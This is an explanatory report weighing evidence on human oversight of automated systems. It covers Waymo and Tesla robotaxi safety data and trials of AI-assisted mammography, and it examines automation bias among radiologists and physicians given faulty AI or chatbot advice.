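The reductions differ greatly by type of crash. At human rates, Waymo's cars would have been in about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. They were in seven injury crashes with pedestrians, against an expected 93. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes was smaller, from an expected 169 to 88.

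The figures do not show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths in particular, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes. If human drivers on these streets were in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would average about 2.7 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, but about 7 percent of the time it would have none by luck. Even a record with no deaths would therefore be weak evidence of an improvement.

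### Who did the counting, and against which drivers

Waymo collects these data, and its own researchers wrote the main studies. The latest to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in intersection crashes between vehicles, as in the newer data. The website applies the same methods to almost five times the distance. Outsiders can check the calculations because Waymo publishes its mileage and links each crash to a report it filed with NHTSA.

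Waymo matches the roads by leaving freeways out of the comparison and giving more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The mileage data do not allow an adjustment for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

Reporting also differs, because Waymo must report even minor contact, while people often do not call the police. Waymo therefore raises the injury crash rate for human drivers, assuming that 32 percent of these crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent, so the correction accounts for only a small part of the gap between Waymo and human drivers.

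The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars without modern safety features. Streetsblog USA (2026) considers it far too low a bar. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering about 25 million miles, also used a stricter benchmark of human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than these drivers, and 92 percent fewer than all drivers. Waymo still has no crash-rate benchmark for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

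The most useful outside check is IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS researchers read the crash reports companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Collision Repair Mag reports that this left 64 Waymo crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, compared with 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion human-driven miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower, with a range of roughly 60 to 76 percent that accounts only for chance variation in its 64 crashes. Its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The analysis was independent, but IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies for descriptions of the crashes.

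Results ranged from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, with 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance at the four-city average rate. Streetsblog USA suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

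The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes another limitation: robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people are exposed to injury. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars therefore probably don't explain most of the difference. The findings apply only to Waymo. IIHS also counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but could not calculate rates because neither company had published its mileage.

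### Remote assistance

In an unusual or difficult situation, a Waymo car can contact a human agent for information that helps it interpret its surroundings. The agent gives advice while the software continues to drive. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, describe the service as having no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely".

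A remote agent who waits for a request cannot help when the software makes an error it does not detect. In Tempe, Uber's software changed its classification of Herzberg several times in three seconds without alerting anybody. A remote agent would have received no request and would have had little time to answer one. Remote assistance is better suited to a car that has stopped or slowed down because it cannot interpret something, such as a road closure.

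The car must also be able to stop safely without help, since the connection can fail or all the agents may be busy. Bad advice is most dangerous if the software follows it despite what the car's sensors detect. Waymo says an independent audit found its program consistent with industry best practice. On its safety website, Waymo does not report how often cars request help, how long agents take to answer or how often their advice is wrong. Without such figures, outsiders cannot calculate the catch rate of remote assistance.

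Waymo's crash rates include some of the consequences of a car stopping in traffic to wait for advice. They count a crash if another vehicle hits the stopped car, but not if two other vehicles collide while avoiding it, because the comparison includes only crashes involving contact with the Waymo. The human benchmark has the same exclusion. Crash rates also do not measure how long a stopped robotaxi blocks a street or delays an ambulance.

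Arizona's early rules show that a human-oversight requirement can be minimal. The state's 2015 executive order allowed automated cars on public roads as long as someone inside or outside the vehicle could direct its movement if necessary. A new order on March 1, 2018, 17 days before Herzberg's death, required companies to submit a written statement before testing cars with nobody inside. It added nothing to the existing safety requirements for cars with a person on board. The NTSB found that the state's insufficient oversight of testing contributed to the crash.

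### Tesla's monitors and the Cybercab

Tesla has operated robotaxis with and without company monitors on board. On September 3, 2026, it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal, accelerator or mirrors. A person on board therefore cannot take over in the ordinary way.

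NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. Tesla had certified that the Cybercab met all applicable federal safety standards, and the agency wants to know how far that certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply. The inquiry does not assess whether the Cybercab crashes more or less often than a car with a human monitor on board.

Crash reports alone cannot show whether having a person on board makes robotaxis safer. US companies must report crashes, but not how many miles they drive or whether a human driver was present for those miles. In the IIHS data, 64 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes happened in driverless operation and 25 under supervision, but the two crash rates cannot be compared without the supervised mileage. Even with that mileage, the comparison could mislead, because a company is likely to use monitors where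 its software is newest or the streets are unfamiliar. Monitored cars could then crash more often even if the monitors prevented many crashes.

### What a test of the onboard overseer would require

Waymo's record shows that a robotaxi service can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers without anyone on board to take over. Because the comparison is between people driving themselves and the whole service, including its vehicles, software and remote staff, it does not show whether the same cars would crash more or less often with an overseer on board.

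*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a closer comparison, by Chen and Shladover, of San Francisco crash rates for Uber's ride-hailing drivers, supervised automated vehicles, driverless Waymos and driverless Cruise cars. But supervised and driverless fleets can also differ in software, company and routes. Isolating the effect of a human monitor would require randomly assigning monitors to cars with the same software on the same streets.

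At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, each group in such a trial would need about 70 million miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect if monitors halved the rate. Detecting a 20 percent reduction would take more than 500 million miles per group, nearly twice Waymo's total so far. Researchers could get results sooner by counting less serious events, such as hard braking and near-misses, if these reliably predict injuries.

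A monitor would also have limited ability to prevent crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS findings, reports that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40 percent less often. So in most of Waymo's front-to-rear crashes, another driver probably hit the Waymo, and a monitor could do little to prevent that.

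Monitors can also cause crashes. One of Uber's test operators took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, though this may have prevented something worse. Waymo has about one injury crash per 1.5 million miles. If a monitor prevented half of these, the service would be safer only if the monitor's interventions caused fewer than one injury crash per three million miles. A careful monitor who rarely intervened might manage that, but no published comparison has tested it.

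## Breast screening with AI and radiologists

Breast screening is easier to study than robotaxis, because programs examine thousands of women in the same way and many of the cancers they miss are diagnosed within two years. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or to screening in which AI did part of the radiologists' work. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial tested the effect of reducing human review, not removing it.

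### Why two radiologists read each scan

Screening programs had people check other people's readings long before AI. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists examine each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), which is called double reading. In Germany, the two radiologists read independently. If either suspects cancer, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In the Swedish region of Skåne, where MASAI took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, and difficult cases can go to a consensus meeting.

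Having a second radiologist read each mammogram adds a lot of work and finds few extra cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one more for every 2,300 extra readings. Double reading can also produce more false alarms, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

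Even two radiologists miss many cancers. Germany's program detected only about 70 percent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so their number is an important measure of how well a program works. When researchers reviewed earlier mammograms, they found highly suspicious signs for about 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers. Better reading could have caught those, but not tumors that weren't yet visible.

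### How MASAI divided the work

The trial used Transpara, a commercial program that gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. The developers calibrated it so that about a tenth of scans get each score. The score determined how many radiologists read the scan and whether the software marked suspicious areas.

| AI risk score | Approximate share of scans | Radiologists | Marks on suspicious areas |
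|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 70% | One | No |
| 8–9 | 20% | One | Yes |
| 10 | 10% | Two | Yes |

Radiologists could see the AI's risk score from the start, but they first read the scan without the AI's marks and then turned them on. For the 1 percent of scans with the highest risk, they were told to recall the woman unless the AI's finding was obviously false. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

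Sixteen radiologists read the scans, most with more than five years of experience. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read. Because the same radiologists read scans from both groups, a difference in skill between two teams can't explain the results.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers, which took two more years to appear. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared.

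| Outcome | With AI | Double reading without AI | Comparison (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | Ratio 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | Ratio 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | Ratio 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | p = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | p = 0.88 |
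| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |

### Non-inferiority and superiority

MASAI mainly tested whether interval cancers would become noticeably more common if radiologists did less of the reading. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept at most 20 percent more interval cancers than with double reading, given the work saved. The upper end of the confidence interval, 18 percent more, is just inside that limit, so AI-supported screening is non-inferior on this measure.

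The result does not show that AI-supported screening was better, because the confidence interval includes 1. It runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more, or from about 62 fewer to 32 more per 100,000 women screened. The observed result was 21 fewer. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reports that AI reduces diagnoses in the following years by 12 percent. An expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, more accurately describes the same 12 percent as nonsignificant.

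The higher sensitivity is statistically significant, but part of the increase comes from how sensitivity is calculated, as the share of known cancers that were found at screening. The AI group had 420 known cancers (338 found at screening and 82 interval cancers) and the other group had 355 (262 and 93), although random assignment should have given them nearly the same number. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers.

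Chance may account for some of the remaining 65 cancers. Others would probably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have harmed the woman, which would make them overdiagnoses. All 65 raise the measured sensitivity. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4 percent, so most of the improvement did not depend on preventing late diagnoses.

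The types of cancer found suggest that many of the extra detections were useful. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue, but the number of lowest-grade in situ cancers did not increase. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48), although Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons only as descriptive. Results from later screening rounds would better show how many late diagnoses the extra detections prevented.

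### What MASAI shows about the human check

MASAI had no group in which AI read scans alone, so it can't show what the radiologists added to the AI. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Jessie Gommers said that the study does not support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still had to read each scan. That is correct, but for the same reason the trial provides no evidence that replacing them would do harm.

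The trial offers some evidence about how much human checking a program needs. One radiologist instead of two read about 90 percent of the scans in the AI group, and interval cancers stayed within the limit. Few experiments come closer to testing a looser oversight rule. However, the trial removed the second reader from these scans and added AI support at the same time, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. Keeping two radiologists for every scan and adding AI might have found still more cancers, or only caused more false alarms.

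Other studies suggest that AI alone is about as accurate as the people checking it. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, two radiologists and an AI assessed the same women's scans. The AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as the two radiologists (95 percent interval 0.93 to 1.04), according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. However, scans that the AI flagged went to a consensus conference, so radiologists still reviewed them before any recall.

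*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with more than three years of follow-up. The AI detected 54.1 percent of cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader, but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3 against 95.2 percent). In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, adding a person tended to reduce accuracy when the AI alone outperformed the person alone. This makes it more important to compare AI with and without a radiologist directly, though the comparison would not determine whether AI may lawfully read mammograms without a clinician.

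### PRAIM and a prompt to look again

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a larger study in Germany that followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The 119 radiologists used software made by Vara, a Berlin company listed among the authors' affiliations. Two radiologists still read each woman's scans, and she counted in the AI group if at least one of them used the software.

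The software tagged more than half of all scans as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a feature that Eisemann and colleagues call the safety net, which covered the roughly 1.5 percent of scans it rated most suspicious. If the radiologist read one of these scans and saw nothing suspicious, an alert then showed the area the software had flagged and prompted a second look. The radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion.

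The safety net backs up the radiologist, as automatic emergency braking backs up the driver. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second reader might have caught some of them. In the other 1,156 cases, radiologists overruled the AI. Nobody will know how often they were right until follow-up shows which of those women developed cancer.

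In PRAIM, after statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent interval 5.7 to 30.8). They recalled women at similar rates with AI (37.4 per 1,000) and without it (38.3 per 1,000). More than half of the extra cancers were in situ. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so it provides weaker evidence of a health benefit than MASAI does.

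The adjustment also matters a great deal because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI. Some read the scans tagged normal in Vara's software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of only about 8 percent. Eisemann and colleagues weighted the data to compare scans that had similar chances of being read with AI, and their result held up in several checks. The result still depends on their having measured everything that influenced the radiologists' choices, which random assignment would make unnecessary.

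### Overruling a "normal" tag

PRAIM also provides rare data on how radiologists check AI outputs that are nearly always right. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 scans as normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of these to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer.

These overrides found 20 cancers that the AI had missed, but added 1,885 needless recalls. They led to about 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with seven across all scans in the AI group. Leaving aside the radiologists' time, the check was worthwhile only if missing a cancer does more than about 94 times as much harm as a needless recall.

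Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the scans the AI tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, instead of 17.6 percent, and recalls would have been 15 percent lower. Because the calculation uses existing data, it counts only the loss of cancers that radiologists found in those scans. Neither detection figure includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

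The tag may have affected how carefully radiologists looked. Without seeing the tag, radiologists working without AI found 25 cancers in 107,164 scans that the software had tagged normal. The detection rate for such scans in the AI group was a little over half as high. Automation bias could explain the lower rate, but the AI group recalled slightly more of these women (12.3 against 10.8 per 1,000), which would be surprising if radiologists were simply accepting the tag. The difference in detection could also be due to chance, because there were so few cancers, or to selection, because radiologists chose when to use the software.

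### Experiments with wrong AI output

Trials in routine screening contain too few AI errors to show clearly how radiologists respond to them, but laboratory experiments can include many more. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave participants a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

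| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI suggested the wrong category. This matches Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that automation bias affects experts too. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so its results don't measure how much the AI reduced accuracy. Some of the 12 mammograms might have been hard to classify without any suggestion. A wrong category also does not always change whether a woman is recalled.

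*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared unaided reading with reading assisted by real AI output. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening program, with a median of 14 years of experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit, a commercial AI system. The researchers had deliberately included 28 mammograms that the AI had got wrong. It had missed a cancer in 14 of them and marked something in the other 14 although the woman had no cancer. Of the remaining 32, it had correctly marked a cancer in 26 and correctly marked nothing in six.

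On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with AI, or from ten cancers found to five or six. Most readers could see these cancers but passed over many of them when the software gave no useful warning, which is an error of omission.

On the 14 healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, readers unexpectedly recalled fewer women with AI than without it, and median specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent. The readers may have been good at dismissing a mark once they had examined the area.

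The order of the readings could also explain the result, because everyone read without AI first. If the readers had become less inclined to recall women by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which is the pattern the study found. Remembering some of the scans could also have affected the second round. The fall from 71 to 39 percent is large enough that the AI probably caused much of it, but a study that randomized the order would give a more reliable figure.

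Some evidence also suggests that readers are more skeptical of AI than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first assessment by either an AI or a person. When the first assessment was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that assessment came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8 versus 85.0 percent) because the AI raised too many false alarms at the chosen threshold. Automation bias in mammography therefore seems to depend on how the task is set up.

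### Where radiologists look

Taib and colleagues tracked the readers' eyes to find out why they missed cancers. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. When the AI had wrongly marked a healthy scan, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. Taib told Hall (2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*) that readers searched less where the AI failed to mark the right area and reviewed its false marks more superficially.

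These changes of about 6 and 4 percent are small compared with the loss of nearly half the detections. Less searching may explain only part of that loss. Readers may also have looked at a tumor and judged it harmless because the software had not marked it.

Jessie Gommers, who led MASAI's final analysis, had more encouraging results in an earlier eye-tracking study with Verboom and colleagues, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025). Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both with and without AI. Their overall accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI. AUC is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen scan with cancer a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen healthy scan. Sensitivity rose from 81.7 to 87.2 percent and specificity from 89.0 to 91.1 percent,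 but neither change was statistically significant.

With AI, radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5 instead of 11.1 percent of its area) and spent longer looking at lesions (5.4 instead of 4.4 seconds). Gommers and colleagues interpret this as a more efficient search. It is also consistent with Taib's finding, since concentrating on the places the AI marks helps when the cancer is there but draws attention away from it when it is somewhere else. Gommers said in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that a low AI score probably reassured radiologists and let them move faster through clearly normal cases. That reassurance is dangerous when the AI wrongly gives a low score to a mammogram that shows cancer.

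Better results in a reading experiment do not guarantee better screening. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane gives the example of computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that American clinics adopted on a large scale. Studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the benefit people had assumed. He advises radiologists to form their own judgment before they open the AI's output. Radiologists in MASAI and PRAIM did this in part, because they saw the AI's marks or alert only after a first reading, but they could already see its score or "normal" tag.

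### When the AI's misses outweigh its help

Whether AI helps a radiologist find more cancers overall depends on how many cancers it flags and how many it misses. Suppose it raises the reader's sensitivity by g on the cancers it flags and lowers it by 0.32, the drop in Taib and colleagues' study, on those it misses. If m is the share of all cancers that the AI misses, the net change in sensitivity is

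(1 − m)g − 0.32m

This is positive when m is less than g/(g + 0.32). For g = 0.05, which is close to the overall change in sensitivity in the Gommers eye-tracking study, the break-even share is 0.05/0.37, or about 13.5 percent. The table applies this to 1,000 cancers.

| Share the AI misses | Extra cancers found where it flags them | Cancers lost where it misses them | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
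| 10% | 45 | 32 | 13 more found |
| 13.5% | 43 | 43 | None |
| 20% | 40 | 64 | 24 fewer found |

A laboratory test with many AI errors can therefore show serious harm even if the same software improves screening. The AI had missed 35 percent of the cancers in Taib and colleagues' test set (14 of 40), far above the break-even point.

The real share is hard to estimate. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening. If every lower score counted as a miss, the share would be almost 13 percent, close to the break-even point. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent, which would halve the share. But MASAI also showed marks for scores of 8 and 9, so fewer cancers went unmarked than these figures suggest. In PRAIM's comparison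 group, the software had tagged 25 of 1,202 detected cancers as normal, about 2 percent.

Interval cancers raise the share, because both versions of Transpara gave the top score to only about 45 percent of them. Many interval cancers were not visible at screening, so distraction by AI could not have caused a radiologist to miss them. The calculation should count only cancers that a radiologist could have found, and nobody knows exactly how many interval cancers that includes.

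The figure of 0.32 is less certain still. It is the difference between two medians from ten readers and 14 selected cancers. Adding up gains and losses over all cancers requires averages, and the average loss per reader may be larger or smaller than 0.32. The fixed order of the readings may also have distorted the figure. Two-thirds of the women in the test had cancer, while in ordinary screening fewer than one in a hundred do. Jeremy Wolfe noted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that the rarity effect applies to mammograms too, but nobody has measured how it changes the effect of a wrong AI result.

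The loss might also be larger for a radiologist who has seen the AI succeed for years than for Taib's readers, who had little experience with such software. In MASAI's procedure, a low score also removed the second radiologist, so one radiologist who had already seen the reassuring score had to find any cancer the AI had underrated. The 13.5 percent therefore illustrates how losses can outweigh gains and should not serve as a safety limit. MASAI's measured outcomes are better evidence about its own procedure because they include any cancers missed because of automation bias.

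Those outcomes apply to one version of the software, one make of mammography machine and one group of radiologists. When Google's system ran at 12 British sites, the scans differed enough from its earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate its threshold. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warned in an editorial that experienced radiologists used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after an update. She recommended that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its patients, according to Hall. In the example above, an update that raised the share of missed cancers from 10 to 20 percent would turn a net gain of 13 cancers into a net loss of 24. Radiologists would probably not notice this in their daily work, because the interval cancers would take months or years to appear.

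## Physicians given wrong AI advice

In the mammography experiments, wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Other researchers have tested whether training in AI, or a better procedure for consulting it, protects physicians from such errors. Several of their experiments used large language models, which give a written diagnosis with reasons instead of marking a scan. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

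### A chatbot with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional resources, or both. A randomly chosen half of the physicians received the chatbot's unmodified recommendations. The other half received recommendations with errors deliberately inserted in three of the six cases.

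Three physicians scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. They did not know which group each answer came from.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

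If these averages cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice the average loss. Based on the unadjusted figures, physicians would then have gotten the leading diagnosis right in about 62 percent of the flawed cases. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some of these physicians never saw the errors. The effect on those who did consult it was probably larger.

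No group worked without the chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether a flawed chatbot is worse than none. Every participant had taken the course, so the results show that 20 hours of training did not prevent automation bias, but not whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a related trial of 60 physicians, also enrolled physicians who already had AI training.

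The trial also planted errors in half of the cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate. A physician who spots one error may become suspicious of the rest of the advice, so physicians may catch a smaller share of errors in practice than they did in the trial.

### Warning lights for doubtful advice

In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations again contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also received a "nudge" consisting of a statement of how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families.

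The physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval includes both a trivial benefit and a large one. A registry entry with the same title, reproduced on the trial-listing site DecenTrialz, lists a planned enrollment of 50. Enlarging a trial can bias the outcome if researchers decide to do so after seeing any results, but not if they decide beforehand.

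Physicians received the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light probably had the larger effect, since a general accuracy figure doesn't show a physician which of six recommendations to doubt. If so, "nudge" understates the intervention, because physicians saw the results of three other AI systems' checks on the advice.

That arrangement should work well on planted errors, because the researchers inserted them into one model's output and the other models were unlikely to make the same ones. It may work less well on natural errors, because language models learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistake. The light would then be green even though the advice was wrong. A fair test would use errors that ChatGPT made by itself.

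### Knee scans and the 45.5 percent

Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital in Beijing also showed clinicians how confident an AI was. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals used knee magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans and medical histories to decide whether a ligament had torn in each of 200 cases. They read every case once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. The researchers randomized which reading came first, avoiding the problem of fixed order in Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment. Average accuracy rose from 87.2 percent without AI to 96.4 percent with it.

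The researchers attributed 132 of the 290 wrong diagnoses that clinicians made with AI (45.5 percent) to automation bias. In each case, the clinician agreed with the AI's wrong diagnosis or made another error, despite having diagnosed the same knee correctly without AI. These were only 1.7 percent of the 8,000 diagnoses made with AI.

The percentage is also a poor measure of how dangerous the AI was, because it rises when the AI corrects more errors. The AI corrected 833 errors that clinicians had made alone. If it had corrected half as many, clinicians would have made about 707 errors with it instead of 290, and the same 132 errors would have been 19 percent of the total.

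The published breakdown of all 8,000 pairs of readings allows a better calculation.

| | When the AI was right (91% of readings) | When the AI was wrong (9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians correct without AI | 88% | 77% |
| Clinicians correct with AI | 99% | 67% |

Clinicians using the AI caught 67 percent of its errors and replaced about 0.7 percent of its correct outputs with wrong ones. Together, the clinicians and the AI had an error rate of 3.6 percent, compared with about 9 percent for the AI alone and 13 percent for clinicians alone. The human check clearly worked here, even though automation bias lowered the share of errors caught by about ten percentage points.

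Part of that bias may be ordinary inconsistency. In about 64 readings, clinicians who had been wrong without AI were right when they saw the AI's wrong answer. The wrong answer can hardly have helped them find the right one, so they probably read the scan differently the second time. Some of the 132 changes from right to wrong must have the same cause. The net loss from wrong advice was about 70 correct diagnoses.

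Clinicians in the experiment worked under favorable conditions, with a single diagnosis to make and no patients waiting. The researchers had also explained the AI's confidence levels beforehand and warned clinicians not to rely on it when confidence was low. The AI still misled them most often when its stated confidence was only 25 percent, and at that level they were less accurate with AI than without it.

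All 20 clinicians whom the researchers later interviewed denied that the AI had misled them. A study of autism diagnosis, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, also found that clinicians' confidence did not track whether the AI was right. Their accuracy was 62.5 percent when the AI suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0 percent when it did not. They felt somewhat more confident with AI switched on, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058). Hospitals will therefore learn little by asking physicians whether they rely too much on AI.

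The Beijing researchers proposed hiding the AI's answer whenever its output fell in the range where it misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. This would have hidden the answer for 16 of the 200 knees. Using the answers clinicians had already given, they estimated that misleading events would fall from 132 to 77, corrections from 833 to 806, and total errors from 290 to 265. They set the range and estimated the benefit of hiding answers on the same data, so the improvement would probably be smaller with new scans.

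### An AI that deteriorates

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarizes a study, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, that tested whether physicians notice when an AI system gets worse. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90 percent to 60, 50 and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 percent. Only 12.5 percent of them volunteered that the AI had become worse, and 37.5 percent said so when asked directly. These figures come from Neely's short commentary on the study, so they deserve some caution.

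The AI was always wrong in the last step, so the physicians' accuracy there was also the rate at which they caught its errors, apparently somewhat more than half. One group had to form its own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. This did not improve performance. In the last step, that group was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

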